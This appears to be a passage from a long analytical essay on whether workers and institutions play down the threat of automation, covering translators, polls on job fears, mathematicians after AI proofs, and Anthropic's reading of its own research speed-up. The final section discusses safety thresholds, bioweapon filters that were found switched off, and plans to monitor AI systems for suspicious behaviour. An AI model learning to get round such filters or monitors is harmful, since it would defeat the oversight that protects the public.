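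These speakers' reasons changed partly because the machine had changed, though a changing list of reasons can also be a sign of motivated reasoning. The bargaining view explains the later reasons better, since they amount to a claim on a particular kind of work. When FIT (2021) argued that translators "are not automatically post-editors", it was claiming the new machine for people with the right training, as the American printers had done in 1890. The printers had a union that could strike, but most translators are freelancers who compete with one another, and their associations can only advise.

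FIT's publications reflect the change in mood. In June 2025 it published an updated paper on machine translation and another on threats to the mental health of translators and interpreters, according to its *Position and Discussion Papers*.

### Jobs

The American government counts translators and interpreters together. Its annual survey of employers leaves out the self-employed:

| May of | Employees |
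|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,410 |
| 2011 | 47,950 |
| 2015 | 49,650 |
| 2019 | 58,870 |
| 2021 | 52,170 |
| 2023 | 51,560 |
| 2025 | 52,060 |

(The first two figures come from archived Bureau of Labor Statistics pages and the rest from WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary*, which compiles the Bureau's data. A change of classification in 2019 makes comparisons across that year slightly inexact.)

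Hartmann had good reason to be confident in 2010, because employment had nearly doubled in seven years. Employment then grew more slowly, peaked in 2019 and fell by 11% over the next two years. That fall came before ChatGPT, and the pandemic probably explains some of it, because it shut courts and schools where interpreters work. The number of employees has barely changed since 2021, so employee numbers alone show no visible effect from chatbots.

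The losses since then are among freelancers. The Bureau's broader estimate for 2023, as reported by the trade publication Slator, was 78,300 jobs, 32% of them held by self-employed people. Its estimate for 2025 is 73,900 jobs, 28% of them self-employed. The number of employees therefore stayed at about 53,200, while the number of self-employed fell by a sixth, from about 25,000 to about 20,700. These figures understate the loss of work, because a freelancer who has lost half of their clients still counts as one job. The Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) reports that the number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

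*AI-Driven Labor Substitution* used Google's switch to neural networks for translation in 2016 and 2017 as a natural experiment on a large freelancing platform. Human translation jobs declined after the switch, both across the platform and for individual translators.

Official job forecasts were too optimistic. In 2016 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 68,200 jobs for interpreters and translators and projected 80,300 by 2026. By 2025 the occupation had added 5,700 jobs, less than half of the 12,100 expected. The Bureau now projects 1,500 more by 2035.

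It is harder to say what would have happened without machine translation. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app. Translators' employment did worse in areas that took up the app faster, as measured by local online interest in it. Something else, such as a weak local economy, could have affected both uptake and employment, so the study used an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the use of Google Translate but affects translators' jobs in no other way. It also ran placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where machine translation should make no difference.

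In an essay, Frey reports an estimate that machine translation prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. That is more than half the number of translators who were employees in 2023. Because employers never created these jobs, the loss fell largely on people who might have become translators.

wxrks' *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, from a company that sells translation software, objects that large firms buy translation through agencies and long contracts, and that their buyers do not search for Google Translate. The objection has some force against the exact number. Still, if much of the work crosses city boundaries, a client in one city who stops buying hurts a translator in another, and a comparison between cities misses that loss. The true effect could then be larger than the estimate.

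Cheaper translation did not bring in enough new spending for the American industry's revenue to keep up with inflation. Frey notes that revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, a rise of about 10%, while consumer prices rose by about 18%. People read far more translated text than before, but they got a lot of it free.

### Pay

The median pay of employed translators rose by 16% between 2019 and 2025, to $60,170, while pay in the median occupation rose by 24.5%. The Financial Times newsletter reports that translators' typical wages are now below the average for the whole economy. In the Bureau's figures, they are above the median for all workers, which is $50,980. Both can be true because very high earners pull the average well above the median. These figures leave out freelancers.

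Agencies have moved much of commercial translators' work to post-editing and cut the rate. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the newsletter's Sarah O'Connor that one large agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and now offers $1.50 for correcting a machine's version. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Others reported that their per-word rates had halved.

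Suppose a translator does 500 words an hour from scratch at 10 cents a word, which comes to $50, and the agency then pays 5 cents a word for post-editing:

| Words post-edited per hour | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| 400 | $20 |
| 750 | $37.50 |
| 1,000 | $50 |
| 1,500 | $75 |

If the per-word rate halves, a translator who works 50% faster still earns a quarter less per hour. That made FIT's advice to stop charging by the word sensible, but hard for a lone freelancer to follow. Speed also depends on how carefully the translator checks the machine's output. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, said that checking properly, with the original and the machine's version side by side, is "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

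In 2016, FIT named specialised legal texts as work that would still need professionals and should pay accordingly. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts between Spanish, English and Estonian told O'Connor that agencies in that field had cut rates per word by about 50% when they introduced post-editing. Professionals still do the work, but at least some of them are paid about half as much per word. This is one person's account, and no official figures cover legal translators separately.

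The best-known figures on literary translators come from the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, which surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Fewer than 800 people replied, only some of them translators, and those who had lost work had more reason to answer. The survey is therefore good evidence that losses had begun, but it can't reliably establish how common they were. Research on freelancing platforms suggests that literary work should be safer than most. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* found that Google's neural system took a larger share of the standardised jobs than of the creative ones. However, subtitling a drama is also creative work, and that did not protect Čermoch's rate.

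Interpreters have done best. The Bureau expects more demand for sign language interpreters because of video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through an interpreter. Interpreters also work in hospitals, schools and courts, where a mistake can do immediate and serious harm. Median pay in government was $74,320 in 2025, against $60,850 in the professional services firms that employ the largest share of the occupation. If the number of employed interpreters has been growing, the number of employed translators must have fallen, because the total has been flat. FIT evidently thinks machines threaten interpreters' jobs as well. In 2024 it opposed replacing interpreters with unsupervised software and reported that some governments were tempted to do so.

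### A person in the process, doing what?

Nunes Vieira's *Post-Editing of Machine Translation* describes how post-editing began as a way for developers to tidy up machine output and grew into a professional service with its own international standard. By 2024 it had become the industry's dominant way of working, according to a Slator market report cited in Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?* FIT's forecast that translators would not simply act as post-editors has therefore proved wrong for much of the trade.

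People stayed in the translation process, as translators had been reassured they would, but in a role few translators had wanted. O'Connor contrasts them with experienced software developers, who have handed over the typing and kept the design. Translators no longer work out how to put something in another language and are left with the checking. "It loses all the parts that I love about it," Čermoch said.

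O'Connor also found that experienced translators were refusing post-editing and less skilled people were taking it on, and heard that more companies were dropping the human check. Bar-Hillel had argued only that a service promising human quality would need a post-editor, so customers who accept lower quality can do without one. In 2016 FIT itself accepted unedited machine translation for repetitive material and for texts that nobody would otherwise pay to have translated.

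### Those who are doing well

In April 2023 an economist at the labour data company Lightcast said in its *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translators "aren't being replaced by AI, they're using it to get more done". The data behind the claim were used in an OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, which covered job adverts in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. The data could show that translators had coped with the early neural systems, but they ended three years before ChatGPT was released.

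Michigan Public (2024) had a better case the following year when it argued that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". Bridget Hylak of the ATA said in the article that translators had been building AI into their work since about 2016. The number of employees had risen by 1,800 in the year to May 2024, but most of that gain had gone by 2025.

At the end of 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed the members of Quebec's professional association of translators for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026). AI had made 29.4% of respondents think of leaving the profession, while 52.8% said it had not and the rest were undecided. More than a quarter felt positive about AI, just over a fifth felt negative and 44% had mixed feelings. Many reported lost work and a shift towards post-editing. Respondents had most often specialised further or taken more training to keep their careers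 going, and many had added services or explained to clients what a human translator offers. Some clients had come back after trying AI, though respondents were often unsure about this.

Only 175 of about 2,750 members finished the questionnaire. Almost four in five of those who gave their experience had been translating for more than ten years, and 92% were certified. Translators who had already quit were unlikely to be on the mailing list, so the survey probably makes the trade look healthier than it is. But AI handles English and French well, so these translators face more pressure than many others.

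The translators who thrive seem to be established specialists with their own clients. Some thrive by using machine translation and others, if O'Connor's interviews are typical, by turning down post-editing. A beginner lacks the reputation and clients to do that. Of the 48 respondents in Quebec who could supervise a student's work placement, AI had made 23 less willing or unwilling to do so.

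## Do people think their own work is safer than other people's?

AI had not made most of the Quebec translators consider leaving their profession. Without a comparison, it is hard to judge whether they were too calm. Pollsters have provided one by asking people about both their own jobs and jobs in general.

In the summer of 2015, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, telephoned 2,001 adults, 1,100 of them in work. Smith (2016) reports in *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* that 65% of the adults thought robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work humans do today within 50 years. Yet 80% of the workers thought their own job or occupation would definitely or probably still exist "in its current form" in 50 years.

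Both answers could be right, even if together they look like self-deception. An occupation can lose most of its jobs and still exist. The same point applied to Bessen's count of vanished occupations. Fifty years is also longer than most careers, so few of these workers had their own wages at stake. Manual workers seem to have seen that their occupation could survive even if they lost their own jobs. They were as confident as professionals that their kind of job would survive (82% in each group), but 17% of them worried about losing their own job to a machine, against 5% of other workers.

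### The gap in the age of chatbots

Recent polls ask specifically about AI and cover a shorter period. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026. It asked everyone whether AI would increase or decrease the number of job opportunities, and asked the 800 with jobs how concerned they were that AI might make their own job obsolete.

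Gallup asked about US jobs overall and people's own jobs in two separate surveys. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) gives the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Fortune (2026) reports the share of workers who think technology is somewhat or very likely to eliminate their own job within five years.

| | Expect fewer jobs in general | Fear for their own job | Gap in points |
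|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 56% | 21% | 35 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Gallup, 2025 | 73% | 15% | 58 |
| Gallup, 2026 | 79% | 18% | 61 |

People have become more worried about both their own jobs and jobs in general, and the gap between the two worries has not narrowed. It appears to have widened, but the change is too small to mean much given the Quinnipiac poll's margins of error of 3 to 4 points. In the Quinnipiac polls, fear for one's own job rose from a low base by more than two-fifths in a year, while the expectation of fewer jobs rose by a quarter. Pew Research Center (2026), which asked about the next 20 years, found a slower rise in pessimism about jobs in general, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

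In four waves of Gallup surveys of American workers between 2023 and early 2026, those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their job would disappear within five years (Makridis, *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*). Workers whose tasks generative AI can do well were also more afraid than others, and that difference began to widen in early 2026. So people do not simply ignore the evidence from their own work. However, the people who use AI most may already have been in the most exposed jobs, in which case using it did not cause their fear.

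The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* suggests that workers' fear of losing their job also depends on what they get out of AI. Among workers with some exposure to AI, about 6% of those who strongly agreed that it had made them more productive worried about losing their job, as did about 6% of those who strongly disagreed, compared with 21% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed. The Boston researchers think this last group had handed some tasks to AI without becoming more productive, and so had the most reason to worry.

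### Self-interest, knowledge or wording?

Part of the gap comes from the difference between the questions. Suppose a firm with 100 workers is going to cut 20 jobs, and everyone knows it. If a pollster asks whether the firm will have fewer jobs, all 100 should say yes. If the pollster asks whether they expect to lose their own job, most should say no, because each has only a 20% chance of losing it. The poll would show a large gap even though nobody was underestimating their own risk.

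Asking about the job market and people's own jobs in the same words does not by itself show whether people think their own work is safer. Around New Year 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asked 2,632 employed adults whether they agreed that AI "is affecting the job market overall", and whether it "is affecting my personal job and career opportunities". About 63% agreed about the job market and 27% about themselves. Both answers could be accurate, because if AI is affecting a quarter of all jobs, it is also affecting the job market.

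A better survey would ask each worker to estimate both the chance of losing their own job to AI and the share of jobs like theirs that AI will eliminate. In the imaginary firm, workers' average estimate of their own risk should be 20%. If it were 8%, the workers as a group would be too optimistic. None of these polls asked for both numbers, so none can show on its own that people are biased.

If workers are calmer about their own jobs because they know them better, their calm should turn out to be justified, and so far it mostly has. When Gallup asked laid-off workers in early 2026 to describe the main reason for their layoff in their own words, only 1% named AI, though they may not always know, since employers need not give the real reason. The Philadelphia answers also follow exposure to AI. People in information, professional and business services were slightly more likely to agree than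 disagree that AI was affecting their own careers, while construction workers mostly disagreed.

People's knowledge of their own jobs cannot easily explain the Boston survey, though, because it asked workers about their own industry, which they presumably know quite well. In December 2025 about 10% were worried about losing their job because of AI, up from 5% a year earlier, but 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 3% were worried about their own job and 65% expected cuts in their industry. These answers are consistent only if people expect the cuts to be small, or expect them to fall on a few colleagues who already know they are at risk.

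If self-interest explains the gap, people should rate their own job as safer than a job they know equally well but don't depend on. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers asked German tax advisers what share of the tasks in four occupations was automatable in 2024, and compared the answers with the estimates of the Job-Futuromat, a tool from a German employment research institute:

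| Occupation | Advisers whose estimate was below the tool's |
|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 99.3% |
| Tax adviser (their own job) | 97.7% |
| Certified tax assistant | 93.9% |
| Auditor | 89.1% |

The advisers underestimated their own job, which fits the "not-us thinking" that Susskind describes, but they underestimated the clerks' job slightly more often. They also ranked the four occupations in much the same order as the experts. Their main mistake therefore seems to have been doubting the software in general, rather than only where it threatened them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of low answers depends partly on how high the tool's estimate was for each job, and the tool may itself be wrong. An employer of clerks may also have reasons to think clerks are hard to replace.

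Asking both auditors and tax advisers how easily a tax adviser's job could be automated would help, since the wording of the question could not explain a difference between their answers. The difference could still come from how well each group knows the job, so the most useful people to ask might be recently retired tax advisers. They know the job well and no longer depend on it for income. If they thought it much easier to automate than working advisers did, self-interest would be the likelier explanation, although retired advisers may still take pride in their old trade.

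In Pew's 2015 survey, 84% of workers under 30 expected their job to exist in 50 years, compared with 76% of those over 50. Self-interest could explain the gap, since younger workers had more of a career to protect, but older workers had also seen more jobs change.

### What AI researchers expect of their own job

AI researchers understand both their own work and the machines, so ignorance should mislead them less than it misleads most people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various activities. Their median forecasts included 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays and 2053 for working as a surgeon. Grace led further surveys in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports the 2023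 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

Each survey asked about complete automation in two ways. One question was about when machines would outperform people at every task, and the other about when they could take over every occupation. The table gives the years by which researchers put the chance at 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
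| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These are almost the same event. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people could also do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference in 2023, because that question was about when occupations could be automated, whether or not employers did it. Perhaps "task" makes people think of benchmarks, while "occupation" makes them think of a person at work, including the parts of the day that nobody would list as a task.

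If rewording a question can move experts' forecasts by 69 years or more, a gap of 40 or 60 percentage points between the answers to two differently worded poll questions is not strong evidence about the people who answered.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected AI research to be automated well after surgery. Either self-interest or better knowledge of their own field could explain that ranking. Surgeons might well have ranked the two jobs the other way round, but the survey did not include them.

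The researchers' interests would not all bias their forecasts in the same direction, either. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the largest group of respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines as versatile as people. The survey drew replies from 64% of the delegates, compared with 31% of everyone approached, and the delegates typically expected human-level machines sooner than the other respondents did. They had built their careers on the expectation that such machines would arrive, which gave them a reason to forecast early dates.

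The researchers did revise their forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. The median date for automating every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Even so, AI companies now report that AI does a growing share of their research, which makes the later dates look very late.

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers runs a group that tries to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he writes that language models can now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights, and that "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared". He still thinks the work is worth doing for its own sake.

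### Mathematicians in 2026

The letter that Gowers did not sign came out of the week in which OpenAI announced, on 8 September 2026, an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and was one of seven that had each carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the events, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take up the comparison and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go.

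Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. They argued that AI companies' race to solve famous problems could therefore harm mathematics even when the solutions are right, and that ideas from AI "would never become fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to develop them and pass them on.

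Most of this is alarm. The signatories saw "a general threat to intellectual work". *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) reports that within days, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, warned its president about the speed of AI development. But the declaration also makes a claim about which part of the work needs people, and that claim is close to the oldest reassurance, that the machine cannot do the core of the job.

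One reading is that mathematicians have retreated to safer claims as AI has improved. When AI systems did well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, mathematicians pointed out that research problems can take nine years instead of nine hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. In *Where I Stand on AI*, Lazić (2026) recalls mostly ignoring AI until May 2026 because the problems it had dealt with seemed irrelevant to the progress of mathematics. By September AI had solved problems that nobody could call irrelevant, and the argument moved from which problems AI could solve to the purpose of solving them. This resembles Kelly's comic list, except that different people spoke at each stage, and what they said about the Olympiad was true.

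The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience for Hinton's forecast about radiologists, made the retreat argument most directly. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026), he complains that mathematicians set the benchmark themselves, put up the prize money and never ruled out computers. When Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven prize problems, they offered him a Fields Medal and did not lament the loss of a good problem. Gans says nobody objected to the AI companies' efforts until one succeeded.

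The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, raised concerns about AI in June, before the Navier–Stokes news. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that mathematicians were also setting up an Association for Human Mathematics before that news. But both efforts began after AI had become good at mathematics, so they don't rule out a retreat. Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI months earlier.

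Other critics compare the declaration with how mathematicians behave. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, argues that a profession devoted to understanding would have taken better care of its students and ideas. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Doğan calls it strange to reward output for decades "and then blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it".

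The other reading is that the medallists gave a true account of what mathematics is for. That account was around before September. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) cites a 1994 essay by William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, written when AI was no threat to mathematicians' work. In it, Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

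Gowers gives an example of what someone can learn from a problem without solving it. At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with the claim that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. Gowers found that repeated subtraction ends in a constant for any power. For nth powers, the constant is n! (1 × 2 × … × n, so 6 for cubes). Gowers didn't prove the theorem, but when these differences came up in lessons years later, Gowers understood them much better than someone who had only read the answer.

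Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds a practical argument that matters more for mathematicians' livelihoods. People who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so a customer cannot simply order answers from a machine and do without understanding. If Cohn is right, those who pay for mathematics have a reason to keep paying people who understand it. The argument depends, though, on the customer being unable to get the understanding from the machine as well.

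I think both readings are partly right. Understanding has long been a goal of mathematics, but never the only one. Gowers wrote 25 years ago that mathematicians range from those who want understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He declined to sign the declaration partly because it seemed to imply that problem-solvers, himself included, had the wrong attitude. The medallists had two true descriptions of their work and stressed the one that a rival could not claim, as Gieryn found Tyndall doing for Victorian science, and they may have done so sincerely.

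The medallists' claim is also harder to refute than the translators' similar one, because it is about people's understanding rather than computers'. No advance in AI can show that people shouldn't want to understand mathematics, but AI could show that they don't need professional mathematicians to do so. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stay bad at the rest of a mathematician's work. If a model could turn its own proof into a textbook chapter that taught students as well as a good lecturer does, understanding would still be the goal, but the reassurance about the profession would no longer hold.

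Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in the same pair of responses that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He expects mathematicians to learn selectively from machine proofs, just as they already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. His employer is among the companies the declaration criticises, so self-interest could be influencing his view too. Universities' decisions will be better evidence than either side's statements. If mathematicians believe that understanding is the goal, their departments should start hiring and promoting people for explaining results, including results that a machine proved first, even when that means passing over someone who has proved more theorems.

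## How AI companies read warning signs about their own systems

Nguyen's employer and its rivals also have to interpret unwelcome evidence, in their case about the dangers of the AI systems they build. As with the universities, their decisions will be more informative than their statements. But unlike compositors, AI companies have little reason to play down what their machines can do, so their reassurances are more likely to be about safety, control or timing.

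Impressive results become unwelcome to a company when they bring obligations. Several AI companies have set safety thresholds, which are levels of capability or speeds of progress at which they have said they will add safeguards. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was preparing to sell shares to the public. It could tell investors that AI speeding up its research was a strength, but a large enough speed-up would cross one of its thresholds.

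### Reasons to play danger down, and to play it up

Anthropic's share sale could turn tens or even hundreds of employees from millionaires on paper into real ones, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz examines the prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares. He concludes that the core business plan is AI that improves its own successors, and that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". An employee who came to think this plan reckless would be doubting the source of their own wealth.

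Critics see an incentive for companies to emphasise the dangers. If a company says its product might endanger humanity, customers may conclude that the product is very good. Strict rules may also favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over small rivals that can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would benefit it. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to mention dangers, because investors can sue if it leaves out a serious risk.

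The argument that AI companies' warnings are advertising explains some warnings better than others. A warning that the next model may be too powerful flatters the product. But in August 2026 Anthropic made an embarrassing disclosure with no obvious sales value: filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' chats for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company credit for revealing alarming things it did not have to, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

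The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that the US Department of War accused Anthropic of refusing to supply AI for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not give way, and President Trump attacked the company. This is evidence that Anthropic will stand by some of its principles even when that damages its relations with the government. It is weaker evidence that the company's warnings are sincere, because the dispute was about how customers may use its models.

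Nobody seems to have tested directly whether employees with more shares judge their company's models to be safer. A company could test this by asking staff in the same jobs to forecast the same risks, then comparing the answers of early joiners, who have large holdings, with those of late joiners. Early joiners may differ in other ways, but a large gap would still be worth knowing about. Until someone does this, the best evidence is how the companies have handled particular warnings.

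### Less than two, or about two?

Anthropic sets its safety thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, under the version in force since July 2026, the company can reach the threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

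On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also read the private version, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

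The public could not tell whether "less than two" meant 1.97 or 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

Anthropic's public account differed less from its private one than AT&T's did. AT&T's engineers projected up to 80% fewer operators, and the staff magazine omitted the figure. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in both versions, but the public one left out how close the call was. The omission still mattered, because a reader who knew that the estimate was 1.97 would have expected the company to cross the threshold within months.

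Anthropic says its redactions protect information that could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to hide training methods, but it explains the August wording less well, because Anthropic could also have redacted the 1.97 from METR's review and let METR publish it. By November the figure was nearly four months old, so perhaps it had become less sensitive. An innocent explanation is also possible, since people who thought 1.97 was probably too high may have considered "less than two" accurate. Motivated reasoning as Kunda describes it would look much the same from outside, since it works by choosing among defensible statements.

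### How much faster, and who was surprised

METR did not rely only on Anthropic's report. From August to October its staff spent eleven weeks going through internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or by three times. The published part of the evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks:

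| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Same analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Same scores, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Staff's impression of their own work, from informal polls | about 12 times |

METR's range extends well below and above the threshold of two, so someone could choose a reasonable analysis that gave 1.4 or one that gave 2.5, depending on whether they wanted the answer to be no or yes. The psychologists found that people flatter themselves most on vaguely defined traits, which is a reason to worry about even a precise threshold when nobody can measure the number well.

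Staff were judging their own productivity, which has to rise much more than twofold for the models to improve twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the rate of progress (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If methods used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.

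Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of the work, so tripling the pace takes nine times the work. Cotra rounds the range for the speedup in methods to two to three times, which takes four to nine times the work. She then raises this to perhaps ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The polls' figure of 12 therefore fits a doubling quite well, although METR treats the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. She concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

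Many outsiders also underestimated the speed-up, which is evidence against self-interest as the explanation for Anthropic's error. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's own figures to argue that its researchers were plausibly working more than twice as fast, though colleagues disagreed. The shared error suggests that the change was hard to see from public models, but Anthropic could see more than the public could, so the outsiders' mistake only partly excuses it.

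### From "not yet" to "met"

In its filings to investors, Anthropic changed its account quickly. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph of the prospectus, and the other two rows come from the risk report and from the document that Anthropic published with its newest model:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 14 August | AI is speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
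| 26 October | The company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | The new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

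The last two rows are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole research effort. The conclusion changed within three months, whereas Kelly's comic worker finds a new reason for the same conclusion every time.

Anthropic based its decision on expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this for a good reason. Benchmark scores reveal a speedup in research only after the research is finished, so a company that waits for them will add its safeguards late. A cynic could say that relying on expectations spared Anthropic from admitting that the August report had been wrong, since nothing observed by July needed to change. But an early declaration also brings the obligations forward, which a company trying to avoid them would not choose.

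Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish, and Anthropic's filing does not say how large a speed-up it expects, or when. The law may also have influenced the filing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to the Associated Press, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to mention a threshold that an evaluator has just said it may have crossed.

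Barnett judged what the printers believed by their rules on apprentices. By the same test, what Anthropic does after declaring the threshold met matters more than the declaration. It plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and do more ambitious security research. It has stricter recommendations for the industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The obligations are real but don't require Anthropic to slow down, so admitting that it had met the threshold had limited consequences for the company.

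Anthropic's ratings of the risk from automated research have changed less than the reasons it gives for them. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that people often give inaccurate answers to the kind of survey Anthropic had relied on, and that the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

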